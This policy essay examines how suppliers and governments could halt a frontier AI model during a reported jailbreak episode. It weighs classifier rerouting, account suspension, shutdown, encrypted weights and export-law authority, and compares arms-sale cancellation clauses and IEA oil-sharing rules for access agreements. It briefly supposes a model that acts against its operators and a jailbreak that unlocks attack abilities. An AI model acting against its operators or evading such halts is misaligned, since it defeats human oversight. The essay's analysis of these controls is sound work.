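The narrowest halt a supplier can impose blocks a single behaviour rather than a whole model. The best-documented example is the repair of Fable 5. When Anthropic's new classifier detects the technique described in Amazon's report, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, while the rest of the service continues to run.

A halt this narrow takes time because developers must understand an attack before they can train a classifier against it. Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. The fallback model must also be safe for the requests redirected to it. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, so the repair matters mainly for harder code, where Fable might find flaws that Opus would miss.

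A cruder form of rerouting can be fast, because it is far easier to tell whether a request involves software than whether the sender means harm. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic could perhaps have sent every coding request to Opus 4.8 while it studied the report. Programmers would have lost the model they were paying for, but a hospital using Fable to summarise patient records would not have been affected. This would not have satisfied Lutnick's letter, which barred foreigners from using the model for any purpose.

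A supplier can instead check who is asking, but better checks at sign-up would have solved only part of Anthropic's problem in June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that much access is indirect. Companies build a model into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, which then pass on requests from people the developer has never dealt with. To enforce a ban on foreign users, each company would have to know which of its employees, contractors and affiliates are foreign and block their requests. Nobody can set that up in an evening, so if an agreement relies on identity checks in an emergency, suppliers and their business customers have to build them beforehand.

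Suspending a group of users is simpler when they are organisations with accounts, as with the foreign telecommunications company. Suspension is a good response when a customer has let intruders in, but it does little against a jailbreak that anyone can type.

That leaves switching the model off, which stops every user at once, including security teams using it for defence. Even this involves other companies, because customers also reached Fable through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored access through its own products first and through the clouds later. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any provider could keep routing requests to a suspended model. A developer that closes its public service can also still run the model internally. This hardly matters if the concern is a jailbreak, but if the fear is that the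 model acts against its operators, internal use may be the most dangerous kind, because the developer's staff may give it access to the company's code and computers.

An ally negotiating for access has good reason to care about the supplier's engineering. If the supplier can reliably block one function or one group of accounts, it has less reason to withdraw the model from everyone.

### Weights in allied data centres and open weights

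A supplier has these options only while the weights are on machines it controls. Compute-for-access deals, which put data centres in allied countries, could change that. If the developer runs the foreign site itself, it can still stop the model remotely. But the host government could use its police and courts to make local staff keep the service running or to seize the machines. It would be tempted to do so if it suspected that the reason given for the halt was a pretext and its hospitals had just lost their software.

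If the ally's own operator holds the weights, the developer needs that operator's cooperation to halt the model. Engineers can reduce this dependence by encrypting the weights and making the servers fetch a short-lived key from the developer, who can then stop the model by refusing the next key. A key that lasts an hour allows a fast halt but leaves the ally almost as exposed to a cutoff as if the developer hosted the model, while extending it to six months protects the ally but makes the halt nearly useless. The encryption must also withstand attack by whoever owns the building, since the weights have to be decrypted somewhere for the model to run. Military networks are harder still, because some have no outside connection to carry a stop command.

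There is no good engineering solution that lets a supplier halt a model whose weights are held by an ally, because the ally wants the weights at home precisely so that nobody abroad can switch the model off. The two sides can only negotiate how long the model should keep running after the supplier wants it stopped.

There is no technical way to halt a model once its weights are openly released. A government can make the developer take down the download page and can punish companies within its reach for running the model, but an effective halt has to come before release. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions for this reason.

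American legal authority, by contrast, is clearest over the transfer that would most weaken American technical control, the export of model weights. The Harvard Law Review essay cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who describes the weights as "the actual technology item itself", and it accepts that access to them is probably a release of technology. Shipping weights to a data centre in Norway would therefore be a much more conventional export than answering a Norwegian's question, and Washington could attach conditions before they left. A supplier can easily turn off a hosted model, but the government's authority to order that is in doubt.

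### The export-control theory

No American statute yet explicitly empowers an agency to halt a dangerous AI model, and neither does President Trump's executive order on AI security. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release, and its important provisions on frontier models depend on developers' consent. In June the Commerce Department turned to export law instead, in what Greenberg Traurig calls the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

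Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. A company can normally look up its product on a published list, but the bureau can also tell a single company in a confidential letter that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Lutnick's letter was one of these. It required no public rulemaking and took effect at once.

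A licence requirement covers only exports, so the department also had to treat the use of Fable as an export. The letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States, as well as their "release" to a foreign national. The release provision rests on the deemed-export rule, which applies to releases of controlled technology or source code. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle studies controlled source code, the law treats the code as having been exported to Canada. On the department's theory, there is also an export to Canada when she types a question into Fable.

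The Harvard Law Review essay objects that answering a user's question releases nothing, because Fable's users never see the technology itself. When the bureau revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that does not reveal the underlying technology. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. If the essay is right, the department had no authority over foreigners' use of Fable inside the United States. It is hard to see what it could have controlled abroad either, since the weights did not move when a user in Paris read an answer.

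The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Another power it cited, to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, is a better match. Anthropic could have invoked an exception for widely disseminated software. That argument is plausible for Fable, which was on public sale, but much weaker for Mythos.

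The government would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the answers. It would argue that access amounts to release if it lets a foreign laboratory extract what the model can do. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, because it has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract capabilities this way. In response, the essay compares models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

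The comparison is fair, but it does not defeat the argument, because a court might think distillation much more practical than reverse engineering. A better objection is that distillation takes enormous numbers of prompts. The risk of distillation could justify controls on customers who send that many, but it does not explain why a single question from one Belgian is an export. It also has little to do with the danger officials described in June, which was a jailbreak.

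Rozenshtein has raised another theory that fits that danger better. Some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop an item that the regulations already cover. A user plainly receives an answer, so this theory avoids the problem of release. But Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and did not specify which controlled items they would help to build. A more careful letter could fix both problems, but the government would still have to explain how a company can release an answer that the model has not yet written.

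Other legal powers don't offer an easy alternative either. The department could in principle add model weights to its control list, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have done so. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services sold to Russia, but the statute authorizing them forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include Fable's answers.

Under the current rules, the objection to the June order looks right, but it made no difference that evening because Anthropic obeyed within hours. Such an order is also hard to challenge afterwards. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for suing federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

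Legion Legaltech Corp. sued over the controls on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. The company disputes that using a hosted model is a release, and it also argues that Fable and its answers are informational materials. The department lifted the controls a week later, and the suit may not survive because American courts generally dismiss a case when there is nothing left for them to stop. The company's best answer is that the government could send the same letter again. Unless a court accepts that, or Anthropic or another developer brings a case during a future halt, the department will keep a power that works mainly because companies comply with it. The next company may decide to keep its model running and ask a judge for an injunction rather than comply.

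### Europe's power and the developers' own conditions

The European Union has the explicit power that American law lacks. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also ask for safety measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not have enforced such a request against Fable in June, because the Act gave it enforcement powers over general-purpose models only from August 2, 2026.

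The procedure suits a slow investigation better than an emergency. The Commission's AI Office can first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A provider normally gets at least ten working days to be heard, whereas Anthropic's side says Washington gave it 90 minutes. The Commission can skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent.

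A European halt also covers only the European market. If the Commission ordered Fable withdrawn because hackers could misuse it, hackers outside the EU could still use the model, while European banks could no longer use it to find flaws in their own systems. The Commission's power is most useful when the danger comes from Europeans' use of a model, or when the threat of losing the European market persuades a developer to fix the model everywhere.

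Developers can stop their own models without a statute, and they can act faster than any government. Anthropic has published a partial account of when it would do so. It is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promises to begin "deploying preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs in the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

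This is weaker than a promise to halt. A mitigation might be another classifier, and the commitment does not oblige Anthropic to withdraw a model. The company's example of a most severe jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then a government would want the model shut off. Anthropic also does the confirming itself. The scale would still have helped in June, because the dispute with the White House was largely about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could do with existing tools, and the two sides had not agreed on how to measure that. Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no common standard for when to act.

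Anthropic has since proposed its own legislation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. On the public evidence, the Amazon jailbreak probably would not have met that threshold. But an official who believed that a slightly better jailbreak could unlock Fable's full attack abilities might reasonably have disagreed.

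### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three serious frontier AI bills by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on when the government steps in and who supplies the evidence.

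The FRONTIER Act has the most fully described emergency power. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the July version would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development and internal use as well as public release, so it could apply to a misaligned model that the developer has never sold.

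The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time for that. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable. The July version also provides for a hearing and review by the courts in Washington.

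This is a great improvement on the June letter, which came with no explanation, hearing or end date. But the June controls lasted only 18 days. If the Secretary had imposed them as a provisional order, they could have ended before the full written finding was required. Allies might then have learned no more than they did about whether the danger was real.

The law would also cover only some models. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who strongly supports the bill, points out that it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The official in charge could raise that number but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the emergency power would not apply to those models. King suggests letting the official move the threshold both ways, or letting a model qualify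 by its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Using test scores seems better for an emergency power, since officials would be reacting to what a model can do.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. Under a licensing system, the government can stop a new model by not approving it, so speed matters less. But a jailbreak like Amazon's comes to light after release, so officials would also need a quick way to suspend a licence already granted.

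A licence also depends on competent testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an earlier blueprint's requirement for checks before release would have real force only once CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also questions the blueprint's reliance on private assessors, suggesting that government testers could be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organisations.

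The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external use. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published it as a discussion draft. The Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency authority would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as Jacobs puts it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In that announcement, the sponsors promise due process but give no time limits for an emergency order.

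Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest of the three and that its biggest problem is timing. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. If the evaluators also start late, the Secretary could spend those 18 months with clear authority to stop a model but no better evidence than officials had in June. Congress could fix this fairly cheaply by funding CAISI now, which King also wants.

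Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another House bill, from Representative Ted Lieu, that would require companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain emergencies. Requiring the switch makes sense, particularly for models that run in other companies' data centres. Letting Homeland Security order a shutdown is more doubtful if Commerce gets a similar power, because an ally with assurances from one department could still lose access to a model on the other's orders.

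The sponsors have paid little public attention to users abroad. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives its purpose as oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which plainly includes sales to other countries. Trahan's summary describes emergency orders against a developer and its model, with no separate rule for foreign customers. Jacobs's announcement focuses on Americans' safety and does not mention foreign users. Hashim and colleagues do not mention them either when comparing the three bills, including MONITOR.

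An order against a model would at least treat British and American users alike, as access parity requires. But a power to "restrict" deployment could also be used to exclude only foreigners, unless Congress rules that out. The July FRONTIER text would apparently make its emergency orders the only federal means of halting a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. If that provision survives in the revised bill and also binds the export-control bureau, it would do more for allies than anything they have negotiated, because the department could no longer use a confidential letter for this purpose. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

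## The supplier's right to cancel in arms agreements

An access agreement that allows an emergency halt needs a carve-out, and someone has to decide when its conditions are met. Under a self-judging carve-out, the supplier decides. Sometimes the wording makes this explicit, as when a state may suspend supply if it "determines" that there is a risk. Other agreements state a condition but give no one else the power to check whether it is met, which has much the same effect. International tribunals have sometimes reviewed even explicitly self-judging carve-outs, but only where the parties had accepted a tribunal's jurisdiction.

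Arms agreements show how such clauses work. Governments have sold dangerous equipment to allies for decades while keeping a right to cancel, and the buyers depend on the seller for years after the sale.

### American arms sales

An ally that buys weapons through the US foreign military sales programme contracts with the US government rather than the manufacturer. The Pentagon buys the weapons, or takes them from its own stocks, and sells them to the ally without profit. The contract is a Letter of Offer and Acceptance. Its standard terms are part of every such sale, according to DSCU's *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions*, a chapter in a US military training textbook.

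Under those terms, the buyer has few guarantees. In the *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* of DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs the programme, the United States commits only to use its "best efforts" to deliver at the quoted price and time. It also reserves the right to cancel or suspend all or part of a sale before delivery, "under unusual and compelling circumstances", when its national interest requires. It can do this even if the weapon is safe and the buyer has done nothing wrong. Both governments agree to settle disputes by consultation and not to take them to any international tribunal or third party, so a buyer that disputes a cancellation can complain only to the United States.

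If the United States cancels or suspends a sale under the clause, it must bear its suppliers' termination costs, such as a manufacturer's claim for half-built missiles. A buyer that cancels pays all the resulting costs. However, the clause does not count merely ceasing deliveries as cancelling or suspending the sale, so Washington could apparently stop shipments for months without calling it a suspension and avoid the rule on costs. The United States also accepts no liability if an export licence is withdrawn before the goods leave the country.

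The United States' right to cancel the sale of an item ends early, however, when ownership passes to the buyer. This normally happens at the manufacturer's loading dock, or at an American depot if the weapon comes from stock. After that, the buyer still needs American consent to pass the weapon to anyone else and must allow inspections.

### Priority without obligation

Allies also worry about waiting behind the American armed forces, a problem that Security of Supply Arrangements address. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can give a contract a priority rating, which obliges an American manufacturer to fill it before unrated orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) explains that any foreign buyer can ask for this kind of help, but that countries with an arrangement get special preference. In return, the Pentagon can ask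 for priority from firms in the partner country.

American law does not bind those firms, so partner governments ask them to join voluntary codes of conduct and make "every reasonable effort". The Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, lists 18 partner countries, plus Canada under a similar memorandum. It lists codes of conduct for only seven of them.

These arrangements are not binding. The Department of Defense's *DOD, Estonian MOD Enter Into Security of Supply Arrangement* uses the word "non-binding" in its opening sentence. Latvia's arrangement offers "some assurances" and mutual support "when possible", according to the Latvian public broadcaster LSM. Presumably neither side wants a legal duty to serve foreigners first in a war. The Congressional Research Service warns that, because the arrangements are not binding, they are more vulnerable in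 an emergency, which is when a partner would need them. It is concerned about American supply, since a foreign company could enjoy priority in the United States for years and then refuse an American request. It suggests that Congress could provide for suspending an arrangement after an improper refusal.

A similar arrangement for AI might help an ally when computing capacity is short. It would not have helped Fable's foreign users in June, because they were not waiting for capacity. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security oversees most of these priority ratings and also administers the export controls that Lutnick invoked against Fable, so the agency an ally would ask for priority could also block its access entirely.

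### France, Germany and the 20% rule

France and Germany have tried to narrow the reasons for which a supplier may refuse an export. A French aircraft may contain German parts, which gives Germany a say over whether France can sell it to a third country. Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia in October 2018 after the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and France and Britain objected. The German broadcaster DW reported that Airbus's chief executive, Tom Enders, warned that manufacturers might need to develop "German-free" product lines.

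Under *France-Germany industrial cooperation in the defence field*, a common understanding between the French and German governments, neither will oppose the other's exports of jointly developed weapons unless its own "direct interests or national security are compromised". A government that wants to object must say so within two months of learning about the proposed sale. High-level talks follow at once, and for major joint programmes the objector must do everything possible to propose an alternative. The two governments turned the understanding's principles into a binding agreement in October 2019.

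A more generous rule covers ordinary components that one country's manufacturers supply for the other's weapons. If they make up less than 20% of the value of the finished system, the supplier's government must license them without delay. The exception for direct interests and national security still applies below 20%, so the supplier's government keeps a veto. *Das Deutsch-Französische Abkommen vom 21. Oktober 2019 über Ausfuhrkontrollen im Rüstungsbereich* (2019), an analysis by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), quotes the paragraph that sets out the rule. The common understanding has no such exception for small components. It also leaves the percentage blank, so it is probably the earlier text, and the governments seem to have added the exception when they made the promise binding.

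The agreement's 20% rule also excludes everything that German law classes as a weapon of war, so the promise is firmest for the least dangerous parts. The promise still has value, because it limits the German licensing office's discretion over those parts, and the office must give reasons when it refuses a licence.

France and Germany signed a successor agreement with Spain in September 2021, and it took effect in June 2022. Britain joined on December 5, 2025, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The text in the UK Government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025) keeps the two-month limit, the 20% threshold and the exception. A country can leave on six months' notice, but it must still honour its commitments for any export whose licence was requested before the departure took effect. An importing state should want a similar rule for AI contracts already running when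 an access agreement ends.

It is doubtful that the original agreement worked well. GRIP (2021), a Belgian research institute, concluded that it had not produced a common approach to exports outside Europe. This is unsurprising, since the wording leaves each country to decide what its own "direct interests" are. The two-month limit seems more useful, because it requires governments to raise political objections before a sale is far advanced. It would work less well for safety objections to an AI model. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak in about two days, but someone else might find a worse one a year after release.

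### The AUKUS submarines

Australia will buy three second-hand American nuclear-powered submarines from 2032 under the AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States, according to Space War's *US submarine group to arrive in Australia this year* (2026). The treaty behind the sale entered into force on January 17, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026) and runs until the end of 2075.

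The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement among the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024) permits transfers but does not guarantee them. Its first article allows cooperation provided that the supplying country "determines" that this will promote its defence and security and poses no unreasonable risk to them, so the supplier itself judges whether the condition is met. Any of the three countries can also leave on one year's notice, though the parties are expected to consult first. Consultation is also the only way to settle a dispute.

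Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president may transfer up to three Virginia-class submarines to Australia, but must certify to Congress at least 270 days beforehand that the transfer will not degrade American undersea capabilities and fits US foreign policy and security interests. The president must also certify that the United States is investing enough in building and maintaining submarines, that Australia has provided its share of the money, and that Australia can operate the boats.

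So Australia pays before it knows whether it will receive the submarines. The certification for a submarine due in 2032 will probably fall to a president who has not yet been elected and could keep the submarine by not signing. Australia plans to spend up to A$8 billion on the naval base that will host the boats, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore*. The three defence ministers confirmed in May 2026 that the plan "remains on track" (Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*), which is reassuring about their intentions but does not bind the next administration.

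Australia's position improves a great deal once it has a submarine. The United States can then demand it back if Australia materially breaches or abandons its non-proliferation commitments, or sets off a nuclear explosive. These are specific events, and Australia controls whether they happen. The treaty also provides that if one party terminates or materially breaches it, each *other* party may demand the return of what it supplied. Washington therefore could not give notice and then use this clause to recall its own boats. (Read literally, a British withdrawal would let it do so, which looks like an accident of drafting a treaty for three.)

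### The pauses in support for Ukraine

The United States used its discretion over supplies to its ally Ukraine twice in 2025. Most of the weapons were American aid rather than purchases, so Ukraine had even weaker rights than a buyer with a Letter of Offer and Acceptance.

On March 3, three days after President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled on camera in the Oval Office, the United States paused all military aid. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed on March 5 that it had paused intelligence sharing too. The United States also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government platform, operated by the American company Maxar, for commercial satellite images. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the cut-off to hitting a mule across the nose to get its attention. Washington lifted the pauses on March 11, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

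The weapons pause was too short to empty Ukraine's depots, and soldiers kept firing missiles already in the country, but the loss of intelligence was immediate. Russian troops were retaking the Kursk region at the time and recaptured Sudzha, its main Ukrainian-held town, within days. How much the pause contributed is disputed because the Russian offensive had started earlier. The satellite platform is the closest parallel to a hosted model, since Ukrainian users kept the images they had downloaded but could not get new ones.

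At the start of July the Pentagon held back some air-defence interceptors and other munitions, citing a review of its stocks. NBC News reported that the military's own analysis had found the shipments would not endanger American readiness. Within a week, Trump announced that weapons shipments would resume.

Anyone with access to the stock figures could have checked the stated reason for the July pause. The March pause was fairly openly meant to change Ukraine's negotiating position, an aim that a "national interest" carve-out easily covers. This is a serious defect in the American standard terms as a model for AI. An ally may be able to accept a supplier that judges for itself whether a model is dangerous, but the supplier has promised almost nothing if it may also withdraw access whenever that serves its interests.

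### What buyers did, and the F-35

The pauses alarmed other customers, particularly those buying the F-35, an American fighter that much of NATO flies or has ordered. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability when asked about replacing his country's older jets with the F-35. Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted Denmark's choice of the aircraft because he feared Washington might demand Greenland and threaten to disable Danish weapons.

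This started a debate about whether the F-35 has a "kill switch". The Pentagon office that runs the programme said there was none, and Belgium's chief of defence said the aircraft was not remote-controlled. No public evidence contradicts them. Under the standard terms for foreign military sales, the United States may build in protection against tampering, but this protection must not affect operations if the buyer follows the technical documentation. Buyers cannot inspect most of the aircraft's software, so they have to take much of this on trust.

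The kill switch matters less than both sides of the argument tended to assume, because the F-35 already depends on American spare parts, software updates and mission data, the files that help it recognise enemy radars and missiles. Most foreign operators get those files from laboratories in the United States. An air force that lost this support could still fly at first, but its information about the enemy would go out of date and more of its aircraft would wait for parts. Washington could therefore ground much of a fleet over time without any switch. The decline would probably take weeks or months, giving the buyer time to negotiate or find help elsewhere.

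Governments' purchases afterwards were mixed. Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft. Denmark chose a Franco-Italian air-defence system over the American Patriot in September, then announced in October that it would buy 16 more F-35s. Britain ordered 12 more F-35s. Within months of the American pause in March, European allies also began buying more from the United States by paying for weapons for Ukraine through NATO.

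The EU made a more lasting change with a €150 billion defence loan scheme, adopted in May 2025. At least 65% of the components, by cost, in anything a country buys with the loans must come from the EU, Ukraine or a few associated countries. For complex weapons, the manufacturer must be free to alter the design without a foreign government's permission. These rules apply Enders's "German-free" idea to America. They also suggest that buyers punish an unreliable supplier slowly, rarely cancelling what they need now but excluding the supplier from the next generation of weapons where they can.

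### Delivery that never happens

In all these arrangements, much of the buyer's protection comes from delivery. The supplier has wide discretion until then, but afterwards the buyer has a physical object that keeps working for a while, and the supplier has to demand it back or wait for it to deteriorate.

A hosted model has no single moment of delivery, because the supplier provides it anew with every request and the customer keeps only the answers. For services, the American terms let the United States cancel at any time before "performance", and a subscription to Fable is not fully performed until it expires. If an access agreement copied the clause, the right to cancel "before delivery" would cover every future answer and so would never lapse. AUKUS gives Australia at least 270 days before a transfer to notice that no certification has arrived, whereas Anthropic's customers had less than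 five hours.

An ally that held the weights in its own data centre, under a long-lasting access key, would be in roughly the same position as an F-35 operator. The risk would be more widely shared, though, because a model that helps attackers endangers everyone for as long as it runs, while an old fighter with stale data mainly endangers its own pilot.

An agreement could instead define a point of delivery by contract. Suppose Britain buys access to Anthropic's commercial models for twelve months. The agreement could treat the whole year as delivered on the first day, so that a change of policy in Washington would affect only renewals and new models. An exception would allow an immediate halt only for danger. This would give Britain the political protection that Australia gets when a submarine arrives, without requiring anyone to keep a dangerous model running. An American government that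 wanted to use access as leverage during the year would have to claim a danger it did not believe in. It could still do so, but that would be harder than invoking the national interest, and embarrassing if Americans were still using the same model.

The European 20% rule is less suited to AI models because it measures a component by its price. A model might account for 2% of the cost of a hospital's software and still stop the whole system when it goes offline. The rule could still serve its narrower purpose of settling in advance that the supplier will not object to minor uses. For example, a French company that builds a product on an American model may want to sell it in Brazil, and a threshold could assure the company that Washington will not object if the model is a minor part of the product.

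### Making the supplier pay

A rule like the one on termination costs in American arms sales might discourage abuse by making it expensive for the supplier state to cut off an ally. The existing rule would deter little, because it compensates American manufacturers rather than the foreign buyer, and a government can apparently avoid it by stopping deliveries without declaring a suspension. A hosted model may also have hardly any termination costs, since no factory holds half-built goods. In June, Anthropic and its customers bore the losses from a Commerce Department order, while the department paid nothing.

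A payment to the importing state would have to work differently. Refunding subscriptions would be too little, because a hospital that loses its software loses far more than the fee. Full compensation would be very hard to calculate, and no supplier state is likely to accept an open-ended bill. Even a large fixed sum might not stop deliberate coercion, because a government seeking tariff concessions worth billions could consider $100 million a reasonable price for them. The payment would also have to come from whoever made the decision. If Anthropic had to pay when Commerce ordered the halt, the penalty would discourage the company from taking foreign contracts without deterring the department.

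Making the supplier state pay for a halt looks more promising against neglect than against malice. The weakest part of the June episode was the time it took to check whether other models could find the same flaws. An agreement could make the first few days of a halt free and charge the supplier state a rising daily amount after that. Under those terms, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable on the evening of June 12, but by the last week of June it would have had to justify the payments.

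A charge on every long halt would also apply to halts made in good faith, and might make an official hesitate to keep a dangerous model offline. The agreement could waive the charge when the danger proves real, but someone other than the supplier would have to decide that, and none of these arms agreements provides for an outside judge.

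## Measured shortages and shared cuts in energy agreements

An agreement can allow a supplier to cut deliveries only when a shortage reaches a set threshold, such as a 7% fall in supply, rather than letting the supplier judge when to cut. Under this kind of exception, a measured carve-out, a formula determines how much each party loses. Others can measure the shortage, and the supplier has to bear part of the loss at home. An oil treaty and a trade agreement contain the clearest examples. In two other energy arrangements, the United States reassured buyers without accepting a numerical threshold.

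### The 1974 oil-sharing formula

When Arab producers cut oil exports in October 1973, the industrial countries failed to respond together. A joint response through their economic organisation, the OECD, needed every member's consent. The following year, 16 of them concluded the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, which set up the International Energy Agency (IEA). The treaty is mainly a pact among importers. It cannot stop a producer from imposing an embargo, but it can spread the damage among its members.

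Each member must hold emergency reserves equal to 90 days of net oil imports, up from the original 60, and keep a plan ready for reducing consumption. If the group loses, or can reasonably expect to lose, supplies equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption, every member must cut consumption by 7% and the members share the available oil. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%.

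The formula gives each country a "supply right" equal to its reduced consumption minus the amount it must draw from its own reserves. A country with less oil than this can claim the difference, and a country with more must give up the excess.

Suppose two countries each normally use 100 barrels a day, all imported. An embargo cuts the first country's imports to 80, while the second still receives 100. Together they have lost 10% of their supply, so each must cut consumption to 93. They now need 186 barrels but have only 180, so each takes 3 from its reserves. Subtracting those 3 from 93 gives each country a supply right of 90 barrels. The second must therefore send 10 to the first, which splits the loss equally between them.

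A separate rule covers a loss that falls on one member. That country absorbs the first 7% itself, and the others make up the rest in proportion to their own consumption.

The IEA's staff decide whether the threshold has been reached, and their finding takes effect unless the members vote it down. Under the 2022 version of the treaty, blocking a group-wide activation would require at least 23 of the 30 countries in the voting table, with 60% of the weighted votes. The United States has 45 of the 190 weighted votes, so it could not block an activation alone. According to the IEA's own history, the founders wanted the decision to be technical because politics would otherwise intrude just when the members most needed to act together.

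Applying the number still requires judgement. The staff have to estimate how much oil is missing, using forecasts and information from governments, diplomats and companies. In 1980 the agency's director, Ulf Lantzke, told members that some shortages would not count, including those caused by strikes or ordinary market movements and those about to end. The full procedure can take 24 days, longer than the Fable shutdown, although members can act at once if they are unanimous.

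### Stock releases instead of sharing

The IEA has apparently never used the sharing formula. American government auditors doubted early on that it would work. GAO's *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* finds that some of the problems they reported in 1981 and 1983 remained. In the same period, the IEA's board recognised that a disruption too small to trigger sharing could still do severe economic harm, and created a more flexible arrangement alongside the treaty. Members can now agree to release stocks without any fixed threshold, and within 24 hours if necessary, according to an IEA pamphlet (2012). They are supposed to respond to a physical shortage, not high prices alone.

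After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the market lost 4.3 million barrels a day at the peak of the disruption, as much as in the 1973 embargo. That October, the Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) complained that the IEA had again looked for a shortage and found none. It called the 7% trigger arbitrary and loosely measured, and said Japan and Germany would probably refuse to share. The IEA waited until January 17, 1991, when the war to retake Kuwait began. It then activated a plan to supply 2.5 million barrels a day, mostly from stocks, according to an IEA factsheet (2005).

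Nobody asked Japan or Germany to share oil, so the prediction is untested. Members have since preferred to release stocks. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022, and in March 2026.

The 2026 action followed the war in Iran, which nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The IEA (2026) called the result the largest supply disruption in the history of the global oil market. On March 11 its 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, compared with 183 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026). Even in a disruption this large, the members again released stocks rather than use the sharing formula.

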